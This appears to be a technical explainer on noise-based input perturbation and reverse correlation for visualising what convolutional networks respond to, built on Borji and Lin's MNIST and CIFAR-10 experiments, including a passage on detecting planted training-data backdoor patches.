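# Input perturbation methods for visualising the features of convolutional networks

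## What is an input perturbation method?

An input perturbation method studies a convolutional network by disturbing its input and recording what comes out. A convolutional network is a kind of neural network built for images, and its behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. The disturbance is usually random noise added to the pixels. The experimenter turns the records from many runs into a picture, whose meaning depends on what was recorded. It can show the pattern that some part of the network responds to, which pixels of one image mattered to an answer, or how much noise can be added to those pixels before the answer changes.

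Input perturbation is older than convolutional networks. In the 1960s physiologists were already using it to study nerve cells and psychologists to study human listeners, and much of the vocabulary comes from these two fields.

### One digit and one small network

Our example input is a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. It is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which a program receives as 784 numbers ranging from 0 for blank background to 1 for full ink. Our example network is a tiny one that *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) trained on MNIST. It labels 99.2% of unseen test digits correctly.

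Its first layer has 20 filters, each a 5×5 grid of weights. To apply a filter, the program lays it over a 5×5 patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the 25 products and a constant. The sum is the response of one unit. (Here, a unit means any single number computed inside the network or at its output.) The program then moves the filter over by one pixel and repeats this with the same weights, until it has covered all 24×24 positions where the filter fits. The resulting grid of 576 responses is a channel, so the 20 filters make 20 channels.

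Suppose one filter has +1 in its top two rows, 0 in the middle row and −1 in the bottom two. (Trained first-layer filters are messier than this invented one, though Birchfield (2026) notes in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that they often end up as edge and blob detectors.) The sum is 0 over blank background, 10 where the top two rows lie on the horizontal bar of the 7 and the bottom two on the blank space below, and −10 where the bottom two rows lie on the bar and the top two on the blank space above. The next step, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with 0, so this channel is high along the lower edges of strokes and zero along the upper ones.

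The program then pools each channel by keeping only the largest value in every 2×2 block. This shrinks the channel from 24×24 to 12×12 and makes the result a little less sensitive to exactly where a stroke lies. A second round applies 50 filters, each spanning all 20 channels (5×5×20, or 500 weights), followed by another ReLU and another pooling step. This leaves 50 channels of 4×4, or 800 numbers, which feed 500 units. Those units feed ten outputs, which are the class scores for the ten digits. The softmax formula converts the scores to probabilities, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest probability.

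A filter keeps the same weights as it moves, so all the units in a channel respond to the same pattern in different places, and a single picture can represent the whole channel. In a small demonstration of the benefit of sharing weights, Birchfield trained two networks to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of an image, then tested them on shapes near the corners. The convolutional network, which passed on only the largest response in each final channel, classified every test image correctly, while a network with a separate weight for every pixel classified 73.3% correctly.

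The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can affect it. For a first-layer unit, this is a 5×5 patch. A second-layer unit takes input from a 5×5 block of pooled values, which come from 10×10 first-layer units whose overlapping patches together cover 14×14 pixels. A class score depends on the whole image. The receptive field provides a check on noise-based pictures, because noise outside it cannot change the unit's response, so any structure a picture shows there is due to chance in the sampling.

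We also need the gradient of f_c(x), the score of class c, with respect to the input image x. The gradient is the list of slopes ∂f_c/∂x_ij, one for each pixel at row i and column j. If the score for "7" goes from 9.00 to 9.02 when a pixel goes from 0.50 to 0.51, the slope at that pixel is about 2. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes the simplest gradient picture as a heat map of these slopes, which for the 7 is another 28×28 grid. Software with access to the weights can compute all 784 slopes in one backward pass.

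### The pattern in general, or the pixels of one image

The invented edge filter shows that "what does this unit respond to?" can be a question about images in general or about one particular image. The unit on the upper edge of the bar, where the sum was −10 and the ReLU made it 0, generally responds to ink above blank space. But on this 7 its gradient is zero at every pixel, because no slight change to the image lifts the sum above zero. The unit on the lower edge has the same filter, and its gradient on this 7 is the filter itself.

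*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, distinguishes feature visualisation from attribution. Feature visualisation generates examples to show what a network, or a part of one, responds to in general. Attribution identifies which part of a given example was responsible for the response. The article also warns that the terms were unsettled, and that some of the literature had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution. The two are easy to confuse when the inputs are digits, because both kinds of result are 28×28 grids with some bright patches.

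Some people write their 7s with a short stroke through the stem. An attribution map for one such 7 would show whether the stroke contributed to the class score on that image. A feature visualisation of the class score would show whether such strokes belong to the pattern that generally raises the score, and it would be the same for every image of a 7. This distinction matters mostly because ReLUs and pooling make a pixel's influence depend on the values of the other pixels. In a network without them, the gradient would be the same for every image.

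Either question can be asked about a single unit, a whole channel or a class score. *Feature Visualization* uses activation maximisation to answer the general question, repeatedly changing an image's pixels to make the chosen unit respond more strongly. Another way to answer it is to use noise.

### The procedure

The experimenter starts with an image x, which may be the 7 or a blank field, and draws a noise pattern n. This is usually white noise, in which every pixel's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, whose standard deviation σ is the noise level. The program runs the network on x + n and stores n with the response r = f(x + n). It repeats this with fresh noise, perhaps a million times, then summarises the stored pairs. Borji and Lin instead use the mixture γ·x + (1 − γ)·n, where γ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all image).

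The summary can take three forms. The first is **the average noise that raises a response**. Start from a blank field, so that the network receives nothing but noise. Borji and Lin ran a million such images through their network, sorted them by the digit the network reported, and averaged each pile. No single pattern in the "7" pile looks like anything. But a pattern that happens to have extra ink where a 7 has its bar is a little more likely to land in that pile, and in the average the pixels that made no difference tend to cancel out. The average noise for one answer, usually compared with the average for another, is a classification image. For a unit with a graded response there are no piles, so one weights each noise pattern by the response it produced:

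(r₁n₁ + r₂n₂ + … + r_N n_N) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)

This is the spike-triggered average. Both kinds of average are feature visualisations, since no particular image went into them.

Input perturbation methods are attribution methods that disturb an actual image and measure how the network's response changes. In the best-known early version, as Bau recounts, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) slid a small grey square across a photograph and recorded how far the score of the correct class fell at each position. Covering most places hardly changed the score, but for a photograph that the network had classified as a Pomeranian, the score depended very strongly on the dog's face. On the 28×28 digit, a 5×5 square has 576 positions, so a map of these drops takes 577 runs, including one for the undisturbed image. Bau notes that the square is an arbitrary choice of disturbance, that the method needs many runs,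 and that the map describes only one image. Replacing the square with random noise removes the hard edges, but somebody still has to choose the strength of the noise, and the map still describes only one image.

The last possibility is to reverse the measurement and find **the noise an image tolerates** before the response changes. Borji and Lin come close to this by mixing test digits with increasing amounts of noise and plotting the network's accuracy. They report an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 on pure noise to 1 on clean digits, much like the curves psychologists get from people. However, accuracy can hardly fall to 0 for every digit. Their network labelled most pure-noise images as 8, so it would presumably still label most 8s correctly under heavy noise. The curve also treats all pixels alike. A finer version would increase the noise separately at each pixel and map how much each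 one tolerates.

For a purely linear response, tolerance is the inverse of sensitivity. If a pixel has weight w, noise of level σ on that pixel makes the response vary by |w|σ, and the noise level that produces a variation of size t is t/|w|. A ReLU breaks this relation. The earlier unit on the upper edge of the bar, for example, has a value of −10 before its ReLU. Its filter has 20 nonzero weights, so Gaussian noise on all pixels makes the sum vary with a standard deviation of √20·σ, about 4.5σ. At σ = 0.1 the sum in effect never reaches zero, and the pixels look irrelevant. At σ = 1 it reaches zero in about one run in eighty. A map made with weak noise and a map of tolerance can therefore differ at the same pixels even though both are correct.

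### Nerve cells, lines and faces

Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, trace the use of reverse correlation in neuroscience to work on hearing by de Boer and Kuyper in 1968. Many nerve cells respond with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. The experimenter presents noise continuously and, after each spike, adds the stimulus from a fixed time earlier to a running total. The method is called "reverse" because it works back from the response to the stimulus. Working forwards gives the same sum but takes longer, because it includes the moments without a spike, which only add zeros.

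For vision, the noise is a flickering image, like the snow on an untuned television. Erich Sutter used such noise in 1975 with very little computing. He recorded the positions of a moving dot on one tape and the spikes of a cell in a cat's visual cortex on another, then played the tapes back slightly out of step. Each spike triggered a camera, and the exposures added up on the film. The film showed elongated regions side by side, some where the cell responded to light and others where it responded to dark, similar to the +1 and −1 rows of the filter above. Ringach and Shapley caution that different kinds of white noise are guaranteed to give the same result only if the system is linear, which also matters for networks.

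Albert Ahumada brought the method to human judgements. *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (Ahumada, 2001) traces this work to 1965, when he was looking for a thesis topic and his advisers suggested taping the noise in which listeners tried to detect a tone. His first visual classification images came in 1996. The observer viewed two short lines end to end, with noise added, and judged whether the right-hand one was level with the left or one pixel higher. Ahumada did 1,600 trials himself. For each of the two stimuli, he took the average noise on trials with one answer and subtracted the average on trials with the other. He added the two differences to get the classification image. Only the right-hand line moved, so an ideal observer would have ignored the left. The image had weight on both sides, which suggests that he was comparing the lines. By the time of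 Murray's review, *Classification images* (2011), vision researchers were using the technique widely.

The easiest version to picture uses faces. A psychologist overlays thousands of different noise patterns on one neutral face and shows the results in pairs. In 2013, Imhoff and colleagues had people judge such faces by how much they looked like a manager. The noise makes one face look a little sterner and another a little rounder, and the participant picks one. Averaging the noise from the chosen faces and adding it back to the neutral face gives a picture of a manager that nobody drew or described. Psychologists commonly interpret it as a picture of what the participants had in mind. However, random choices would also average to some faint pattern, so one needs a way to tell the two apart, and this is also true when the method is applied to a network.

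A network is in several ways easier to test than a person. A trained classifier like the one above always gives the same response to the same input, whereas people judge the same noisy image differently on different occasions, and Ahumada has to include that inconsistency in his model of the observer. A network also doesn't tire. In one of their experiments, Borji and Lin ran a million 32×32 noise images through a large network in about two minutes on a single graphics processor.

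An advantage of the method is that it works on any system that gives a response to an input, and it makes few assumptions about what happens in between. A classification image requires only the reported label for each noise pattern, not weights, gradients or class scores, so one can make it for a classifier on someone else's server. To average noise for a channel inside the network, however, the experimenter has to be able to read the channel's values, though not the weights.

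## Why does averaging random noise reveal what a unit responds to?

In a simple example, a unit has three input pixels and the filter w = (1, 0, −1). Its bias (the constant added to the weighted sum) is zero, and a ReLU follows. The image is blank, so the unit receives only a noise pattern ε = (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃), and its response is f(ε) = max(0, ε₁ − ε₃). Each noise value comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1.

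Suppose an experimenter who doesn't know the filter first draws the pattern (0.9, −1.4, −0.3). The response is 1.2, and multiplying the pattern by this response gives (1.08, −1.68, −0.36). The next pattern, (−0.5, 0.8, 0.6), has a negative weighted sum, so the response is 0 and the pattern adds nothing. Over many draws, the average of these products approaches (0.5, 0, −0.5), which is the filter at half size. The second pixel has no effect on the response, so its −1.68 cancels out against values from later patterns.

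The spike-triggered average defined earlier divides the sum of the products by the total response instead of the number of patterns. The mean response here is about 0.56, so that definition would give (0.89, 0, −0.89) for the same data. The two averages differ only in scale, and we divide by the number of patterns from here on because it makes the algebra simpler.

### Why the filter comes back

The argument covers any unit that applies a filter w and then a nonlinearity g, so that f(ε) = g(w·ε). Here w·ε is the weighted sum w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + …, and g can be a ReLU, a step or almost any other function of one number. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) gives a proof without calculus by grouping the noise patterns into pairs.

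Consider the pattern (2, 1, 1) and its mirror image on the other side of the line through w, which is (−1, −1, −2). The squares of the values add up to 6 in both, so the two patterns have the same length and Gaussian noise produces them equally often. Both have the weighted sum 1, so they get the same response whatever g is. Added together they make (1, 0, −1), which is w. Every noise pattern has a partner of this kind, and every pair adds up to some multiple of w, so the overall average must be a multiple of w too:

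average of ε·g(w·ε) = c·w, where c = average of (w·ε)·g(w·ε), divided by |w|²

For a ReLU with zero bias, c is σ²/2, which gives the 0.5 in the example. If the response falls as the sum rises, c is negative and the picture has its signs reversed. We cannot recover the size of w, because a unit with twice the weights and a g half as sensitive would respond identically.

Once the direction of w is known, g can be estimated simply by sorting the noise patterns by their weighted sum and averaging the responses within each narrow range. Chichilnisky did this for nerve cells in the retinas of monkeys and salamanders, then checked whether a filter followed by a nonlinearity was a good enough model. For one monkey cell, the model predicted the spikes on a new trial with a typical error of 0.384 spikes per time bin, barely worse than the 0.382 obtained by averaging the responses to nine earlier repeats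 of the same stimulus. This check is unnecessary for a first-layer unit of a convolutional network, which is a filter followed by a ReLU by construction. Deeper units combine many ReLUs and generally don't have this form.

### Noise with no preferred direction

The pairing works only if a pattern and its mirror image are equally likely. This holds when the probability of a pattern depends only on its length, a property called spherical symmetry. Gaussian white noise is the only white noise with this property. Uniform noise and binary noise (each pixel either +1 or −1) are white but are biased towards the corners of the space of possible patterns.

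A unit with two input pixels and the filter w = (2, 1) is enough to show the damage. Binary noise on two pixels has only four patterns, so we can compute the averages exactly.

| Noise pattern | Weighted sum | Response: 1 if sum is above 0 | Response: 1 if sum is above 2 | Response: ReLU, zero bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
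| (−1, −1) | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average of noise × response** | | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | (1, 0.5) |

The first step function wrongly makes the second pixel seem irrelevant, and the second step function wrongly makes the two pixels seem equally important. More samples would not correct either error. Gaussian noise would give a multiple of (2, 1) in every column.

The ReLU column is correct because max(0, s) = s/2 + |s|/2, the sum of a linear part and an absolute-value part. The absolute value is the same for a pattern and its negative, so that part cancels, and any white noise recovers the filter from the linear part. Chichilnisky lists linear and half-rectified responses as the safe cases for binary noise, which excludes a ReLU with the nonzero bias that most trained units have.

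Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, simulated the same problem for a unit with an S-shaped nonlinearity. Sparse noise, with one nonzero pixel at a time, biased the average towards a single pixel, while uniform noise biased it towards a corner. Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, proves that for any noise without spherical symmetry, some nonlinearity makes the average converge to the wrong direction. The error may still be small for a given unit. Schwartz and colleagues advise repeating the measurement with Gaussian noise, which is easy to do with a network.

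### Average noise and average gradient

For deeper units and class scores we need a result that doesn't assume a single filter. Stein's lemma is such a result. For Gaussian white noise added to an image x,

average of ε·f(x + ε) = σ² × average of ∇f(x + ε)

The left side is the covariance of the noise with the response, since the noise has mean zero. The right side is the gradient of f, averaged over the noisy inputs.

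With one pixel the proof takes two steps. The Gaussian density p(ε) has the slope p′(ε) = −(ε/σ²)·p(ε), so ε·p(ε) can be replaced by −σ²·p′(ε):

∫ f(x + ε)·ε·p(ε) dε = −σ² ∫ f(x + ε)·p′(ε) dε = σ² ∫ f′(x + ε)·p(ε) dε

The last step is integration by parts, which moves the derivative from p to f and removes the minus sign. With many pixels, the same calculation applies to each one. In the three-pixel example, the gradient is w whenever ε₁ exceeds ε₃ and zero otherwise. Each case occurs half the time, so the average gradient is w/2 = (0.5, 0, −0.5), as before.

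The lemma connects methods that need only the network's responses (its left side) to methods that need gradients (its right side). Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) use it in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* to compare two methods. SmoothGrad makes an attribution map by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of one image. The other method fits a linear model to the network's responses to such copies. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same map, given enough copies.

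*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* includes a proof that this map is the gradient at x of a blurred version of the network, f_σ, rather than of the network f itself. The value f_σ(x) is the average response to noisy copies of x. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the covariance estimate as unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function and biased for that of the original. For the earlier unit on the upper edge of the 7's bar, the gradient on the clean image is zero, but the average gradient at σ = 1 is about an eightieth of the filter, because the noise occasionally switches the unit on.

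Blurring also explains why the method works on bare labels. Let the response be 1 when the network answers "7" and 0 otherwise. This function is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, yet the average noise is not zero. (Integration by parts fails at the jumps.) What survives is the version with the blurred function:

average of ε·f(x + ε) = σ² × gradient of f_σ at x

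Here f_σ(x) is the probability that the network answers "7" when it receives x plus noise, which is also the share of noise patterns that land in the "7" pile. The average of that pile is therefore σ² times the gradient of f_σ(x), divided by f_σ(x).

### How many noise patterns are enough

In the three-pixel example, the product ε₁·f(ε) has a mean of 0.5 and a mean square of 2, so its standard deviation is √(2 − 0.25), or about 1.32. The sampling error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √N, where N is the number of patterns. With 100 patterns, the error is about 0.13 on the first pixel and 0.10 on the second, whose true value is 0. With 10,000 patterns, the error on the first pixel falls to about 0.013.

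In a 28×28 image, the same unit would have 782 pixels with zero weight. After 100 patterns, the average at each of these pixels has a random error of about 0.1, but the two pixels with nonzero weights, near 0.5 and −0.5, will usually still stand out. A filter of the same overall length spread evenly over all 784 pixels is much harder to see. Its weights are about 0.05 each, so the average should be about 0.025 per pixel, a quarter of the random error.

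For a ReLU with zero bias and a large number of input values d, the error of the whole picture relative to the length of the true average is about √(2d/N), where N is the number of noise patterns. Reducing this error to 10% takes N = 200d patterns, which is about 157,000 for MNIST and 30 million for a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values. A first-layer unit with a 5×5 receptive field needs only about 5,000, because the experimenter can ignore the pixels outside that field.

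The same square-root relationship holds for recordings from neurons. Paninski proves that for Gaussian noise the error in the filter's direction grows as √(d − 1) and shrinks as one over the square root of the number of spikes. Schwartz and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from work on the visual cortex that there should be at least 100 spikes per dimension. If we count noise images instead of spikes, that would be 78,400 images for MNIST, with an error of about 14% by the formula above. Borji and Lin found that their averages began to look like digits after only 10,000 noise images, about 13 per pixel, presumably because people can make out a shape long before its individual pixels are accurate.

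Estimates that use gradients need many fewer samples. Each gradient in the three-pixel example is either w or zero, so averaging 100 of them gives an error of 0.05 for the first pixel and no error for the second. Agarwal and colleagues derive bounds on the number of samples sufficient for a given accuracy. The bound grows as log d with gradients and as d log d without them. Going from MNIST to the large colour image, with everything else fixed, multiplies the bound by less than 2 with gradients and by at least 190 without them. These are upper bounds, and both methods needed far fewer samples in their experiments, though the gradient method still converged faster.

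To test whether a faint picture in the average could be due to chance, Schwartz and colleagues shift the spike record relative to the stimulus record by a random amount, which breaks the link between them, and recompute the average. They repeat this 1,000 times and trust the real average only if its length falls outside the range expected by chance, for instance a 95% interval. For a network, where the noise images have no time order, shuffling the responses among the images breaks the link in the same way.

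### When the average is blank

Suppose the unit's response is (w·ε)². Any noise pattern and its negative get the same response, so their contributions cancel and the expected average is zero however many patterns one draws. The gradient, 2(w·ε)w, also averages to zero because it points along w as often as against it. Complex cells, a type of nerve cell in the visual cortex, behave roughly like this, responding about equally to a pattern and its photographic negative. A network can produce the same symmetry by adding two ReLUs with opposite filters, since max(0, s) + max(0, −s) = |s|, where s = w·ε.

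A unit with a blank average may therefore still respond to its input. Spike-triggered covariance can reveal what the unit responds to by measuring the spread of the noise patterns that drive it. The method subtracts the spike-triggered average from every noise pattern, multiplies the values of each pair of pixels, and averages these products across patterns, weighted by the unit's responses. This gives a matrix with one row and one column per pixel.

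For the squared response with w = (1, 0, −1) and σ = 1, the rows of the matrix are (2, 0, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 2). Unweighted noise would give 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so in the patterns that drive the unit, the first and third pixels vary more than usual and tend to have opposite signs. The picture comes from the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it stretches without turning. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted noise in that direction. Here the variance is 3 along (1, 0, −1) and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. The direction of largest variance therefore gives the filter, but not its sign, because w and −w produce the same responses.

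Schwartz and colleagues tried this on a simulated complex cell that squares the outputs of two filters and adds them. The stimuli had 48 dimensions, and 50,000 of them produced 4,298 spikes. The average showed no structure, but two eigenvalues were clearly larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors spanned the same plane as the two filters. They may not be the filters themselves, because any two directions in that plane describe the responses equally well. The method can also find directions that suppress a response, because the variance along them is unusually small.

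Even a clear average can mislead when a unit combines several filters. In another of these simulations, a unit half-rectified and squared the outputs of four filters with different orientations, then added the results. The spike-triggered average was a spot with a surround and no orientation, unlike any of the four filters. The deeper layers of a convolutional network should produce similar blends, since a unit there draws on many channels and pooling mixes nearby positions.

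Paninski proves that spike-triggered covariance requires Gaussian noise, while spherically symmetric noise is enough for the average. When Schwartz and colleagues used binary noise on a simulated cell with two suppressing filters, the analysis found four, two of which did not exist. The covariance matrix also grows quickly with input size, from 325 distinct entries for a 5×5 receptive field to 307,720 for an MNIST digit and about 11 billion for the 224×224 colour image.

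There is a second-order counterpart to Stein's lemma. It concerns the Hessian, the table of how much the slope at one pixel changes when another pixel changes. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its slopes are constant within each piece and its Hessian is zero almost everywhere. The blurred function f_σ does have a useful Hessian, and for Gaussian white noise it satisfies

average of f(x + ε)·(εεᵀ − σ²I) = σ⁴ × Hessian of f_σ at x

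where εεᵀ is the table of pairwise products and I has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. In the squared example both sides equal 2wwᵀ. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, estimate the same Hessian from gradients, by multiplying each noise pattern by the gradient at the corresponding noisy input. On networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report that it captured interactions between pixels better than the usual workaround, which is to replace every ReLU with a smooth curve.

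### Noise with correlated pixels

White noise contains little that resembles an image, so experimenters sometimes prefer smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The average then also shows pixels that don't affect the unit but are correlated with pixels that do. Suppose the first two pixels in the three-pixel example have a correlation of 0.5, while the third remains independent. The average becomes (0.5, 0.25, −0.5), and the second pixel appears to matter although its weight is zero.

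If the noise is Gaussian, the correction is exact. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise. Stein's lemma becomes

average of ε·f(x + ε) = Σ × average of ∇f(x + ε)

and multiplying the average by the inverse of Σ removes the effect of the correlations. In the example this restores (0.5, 0, −0.5). Borji and Lin point out that the corrected average is the same as an ordinary least-squares regression of the responses on the noise. For spike-triggered covariance, one looks for directions in which the variance of the weighted noise is unusually large or small relative to that of the original noise.

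The correction removes only the effect of correlations. Photographs would still not be spherically symmetric after it, so Paninski warns that averages made with natural stimuli should be interpreted cautiously. Very smooth noise causes another problem. It contains hardly any fine detail, so the inverse of Σ has to amplify what little there is, along with its sampling error. If the noise has no variation at all in some direction, Σ has no inverse, and no number of samples will show how the unit responds in that direction.

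## What does noise reveal about the classes a small network has learned?

Averaging the noise images that a network labels "7" gives an estimate of how to change a blank image to make that label more likely. Borji and Lin computed this average for each of the ten digits, using the small MNIST network described earlier. They report using one million noise images, but the counts above their pictures add up to ten million, so the figures below are based on ten million.

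Borji and Lin found the digits easy to recognise in the averages for 0 to 7. Weighting each noise image by the network's confidence, or keeping only the confident answers, hardly changed the pictures. When Borji and Lin fed the averages back into the network, it labelled nine of the ten correctly and labelled the average for 8 as a 2. This is encouraging for a method that uses only labels. However, the judgement that the pictures look like digits is informal, since they report no test in which people named the digits without knowing the answers.

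### Why most noise is an "8"

The network distributed its labels very unevenly across the ten digits. According to Borji and Lin's counts, it labelled 9,151,544 of the ten million noise images as 8, 605,723 as 2 and 213,157 as 3. It labelled the remaining 29,576 as one of the other seven digits, including only 326 as 1.

Borji and Lin suggest that this is because 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits, but their results for other classifiers make this explanation doubtful. They repeated the experiment with logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and scores each digit with a single weighted sum of the 784 pixels. It labelled 56% of the noise images as 6 and only 0.05% as 8. They also tried a network without convolutions and a recurrent network, which processes the image as a sequence. The most common label was 8 for one of these and 3 for the other, and neither labelled any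 noise image as 1. So the most common label depends on the classifier as well as on the shapes of the digits. None of these classifiers can answer "not a digit", so they must label every noise image as some digit, and training on clean digits does little to determine which one.

An average of 326 noise images shows a recognisable 1 because those images are very unusual. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian and the boundary of the region labelled "1" is flat. If only one noise image in 30,000 falls inside the region, the boundary must be about 4σ from the centre of the noise, and the images beyond it lie 4.2σ out in the same direction on average. The random error in an average of 326 images, taken over all 784 pixels together, has a length of √(784/326)·σ, or about 1.6σ. The pattern, at 4.2σ, is therefore more than twice as large as the error.

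The images in the "8" pile are ordinary noise images, and the same calculation gives their average a length of only 0.17σ. The ten averages, weighted by the sizes of their piles, must add up to the average of all the noise, which has no pattern. Since 2 and 3 have by far the largest piles after 8, the average for 8 must be roughly a faint negative of their averages. This would explain why it doesn't look like an 8, and probably also why the network didn't label it as one.

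### Using the averages as templates

To measure how much information the averages contain, Borji and Lin used them to classify the MNIST test digits. They multiplied each average by the test digit, pixel by pixel, added up the products, and chose the class with the largest sum. They did the same with the mean training image of each class and with the weights of the logistic regression. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

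| Template for each class | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average noise, convolutional network | 25.8% | 23.71% |
| Average noise, logistic regression | 47.6% | not reported |
| Mean training image | 63.1% | 28.69% |
| Logistic regression weights | 83.8% | not reported |

The averages from the convolutional network do much better than guessing but much worse than mean digits, which require labelled training data. The comparison slightly disadvantages the averages because the sum of products depends on a template's magnitude as well as its pattern, so the faint average for 8 will seldom give the largest sum. Scaling all ten averages to the same magnitude might raise the 25.8%.

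CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. For these photographs, Borji and Lin used a larger network, with six convolutional layers, and a million colour noise images of 32×32 pixels. The averages did not resemble the classes. Borji and Lin suggest this may be because the photographs are less well aligned than the digits. A 7 in MNIST always has its bar near the top, whereas a cat can be anywhere in the photograph and face any direction.

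The accuracy of the mean images fits this explanation. The mean training image of each class classifies only 28.69% of the photographs it was made from correctly, so a single noise average is unlikely to do well. The unrecognisable noise averages for CIFAR-10 achieve almost three quarters of the mean images' improvement over guessing, while the recognisable ones for MNIST achieve only 30%.

### Do digit-like pictures mean human-like features?

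The averages from logistic regression, the network without convolutions and the recurrent network don't look like digits. Borji and Lin conclude that convolutional networks may extract features in the same way as the human visual system, and so may share some of its mechanisms and biases.

Their template test is evidence against this. The averages from logistic regression look less like digits but classify almost twice as many digits correctly. So a picture can contain a lot of information for telling digits apart without looking like a digit to us.

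With Gaussian noise, logistic regression's average image for "7" doesn't look like a 7, even though the classifier labels 92.46% of test digits correctly. The average is a mixture of the differences between the weights for 7 and the weights for each of the other digits. These differences are large where ink helps to separate a 7 from another digit and near zero where it doesn't, so the image accurately shows what the classifier does.

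In *Probing machine-learning classifiers using noise, bubbles, and reverse correlation*, Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2021) distinguish between *discriminative* information, the part of the input that most influences the classifier's decision, and *represented* information, which is what is most typical of a category. The stem of a 7 is typical of 7s, but it does little to separate a 7 from a 1. A digit-like picture seems to show represented information, so it may not show how the network decides.

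The convolutional network's noise averages may also look like digits because they are smoother, and people recognise strokes more easily in a smooth picture. The network's shared filters and pooling tend to give neighbouring pixels similar effects on its answer, which should smooth the averages. Logistic regression has a separate weight for every pixel, and nothing forces neighbouring weights to be similar. One could test this explanation by slightly blurring the averages from logistic regression and asking people to name the digits.

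If a resemblance on MNIST is evidence that the network has human-like features, the lack of one on CIFAR-10 should be evidence against that claim. Borji and Lin attribute the lack of resemblance to poor alignment, but good alignment could equally explain the resemblance on MNIST. A fair test would compare the network's averages with classification images from people who labelled the same noise, but Borji and Lin don't report one.

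### A planted feature

Planting a feature in the training data is a better test, because the experimenter knows what the picture should show. Borji and Lin put a 3×3 patch in the shape of an x in the top left corner of half the 0s in the MNIST training set, and relabelled those images as 1s. In a second training set, they put a c-shaped patch in the top right corner of half the 8s and relabelled them as 9s. They trained a new network on each set.

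Both networks classified clean test digits almost perfectly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed their backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network give the wrong answer. When Borji and Lin added the patch to every 0 in the test set, the first network misclassified all of them. The second network misclassified all the patched 8s.

The noise averages showed strong activity where the patches had been, but otherwise looked like the averages from the untampered network. Borji and Lin got a similar result on CIFAR-10 after putting an H-shaped patch in the top right corner of half the bird images and labelling those images as cats. The patch was visible in the CIFAR-10 averages, although they otherwise show nothing recognisable.

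For comparison, Borji and Lin computed the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels and averaged it over the training images. This average also showed the patch, but more faintly, possibly because most clean digits are far from any boundary between classes and so have small gradients, while the noise averages depend only on where the boundaries are. The noise method also has the advantage of not needing the training data.

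I think this is the best evidence in the paper that noise averages show something real about a network, but it is a favourable case. The patch always had the same position and shape. A patch that moved around would be spread thinly over the whole average, like the cats in CIFAR-10. On MNIST it was also in a corner, where digits have hardly any ink and a bright spot is easy to notice. Borji and Lin also knew where to look, and they don't report how often someone who didn't know would find the patch, or would wrongly suspect a clean network.

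### Noise is not a digit

A more general objection to all of these experiments is that white noise is nothing like the images the network learned from. An MNIST digit is mostly blank, with a few connected strokes, and white noise will practically never produce anything like it. We may therefore learn little about how the network responds to digits from how it responds to noise.

By the earlier formula, the average for "7" is proportional to a gradient at the blank image. The gradient at a real 7 may be different, because different ReLUs are active there. This matters less for logistic regression, whose class scores have the same gradients everywhere. For a convolutional network, we have to find out by experiment how much the gradients differ.

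Borji and Lin mixed an average with a test image, either noise or a real digit, giving the average a weight of γ and the image a weight of 1 − γ. They then counted how often the network gave the label of the average. Without mixing, this happens 10% of the time. At γ = 0.5, the rate rose to 20.7% with noise but only to 10.2% with a digit. At γ = 0.8, it was 66.6% with noise and 21.4% with a digit, which by then had only a fifth of its original contrast.

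So the averages have almost no effect on digits until the digits have nearly disappeared. Clean digits are hard to change with other patterns too. When Borji and Lin used mean digits instead of noise averages, a half-and-half mixture gave the intended label for 84.2% of the noise images but only 28% of the digits. Part of the difference must therefore be due to the digits being hard to change, and we can't tell from the experiment how much is due to the averages being wrong for them.

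### Noise with some structure in it

One way to answer the objection about distance from the data is to use noise that looks more like the training data. Borji and Lin did this, mainly to use fewer noise images.

They borrowed a method from Greene (2014), who had used it to study what people expect to see in scenes. It builds images from Gabor wavelets, which are small patches of stripes that fade out towards the edges. For MNIST, Borji and Lin used wavelets at three sizes, four orientations and two positions of the stripes, tiled across the image, which makes 960 in all. The noise images come out of four steps:

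1. Find the weights for the 960 wavelets that best reproduce each of the 60,000 training digits.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the combinations of weights that vary most from digit to digit. Borji and Lin kept 250 combinations, which account for 96.1% of the variance.
3. Draw a random amount of each combination, within the range that occurs in real digits.
4. Convert the result back to wavelet weights and add up the wavelets to get an image.

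The result is a smooth, blotchy image with hints of strokes. With a million of these images, the averages looked more like digits than before, and their accuracy as templates rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the same method reached 41.21% accuracy.

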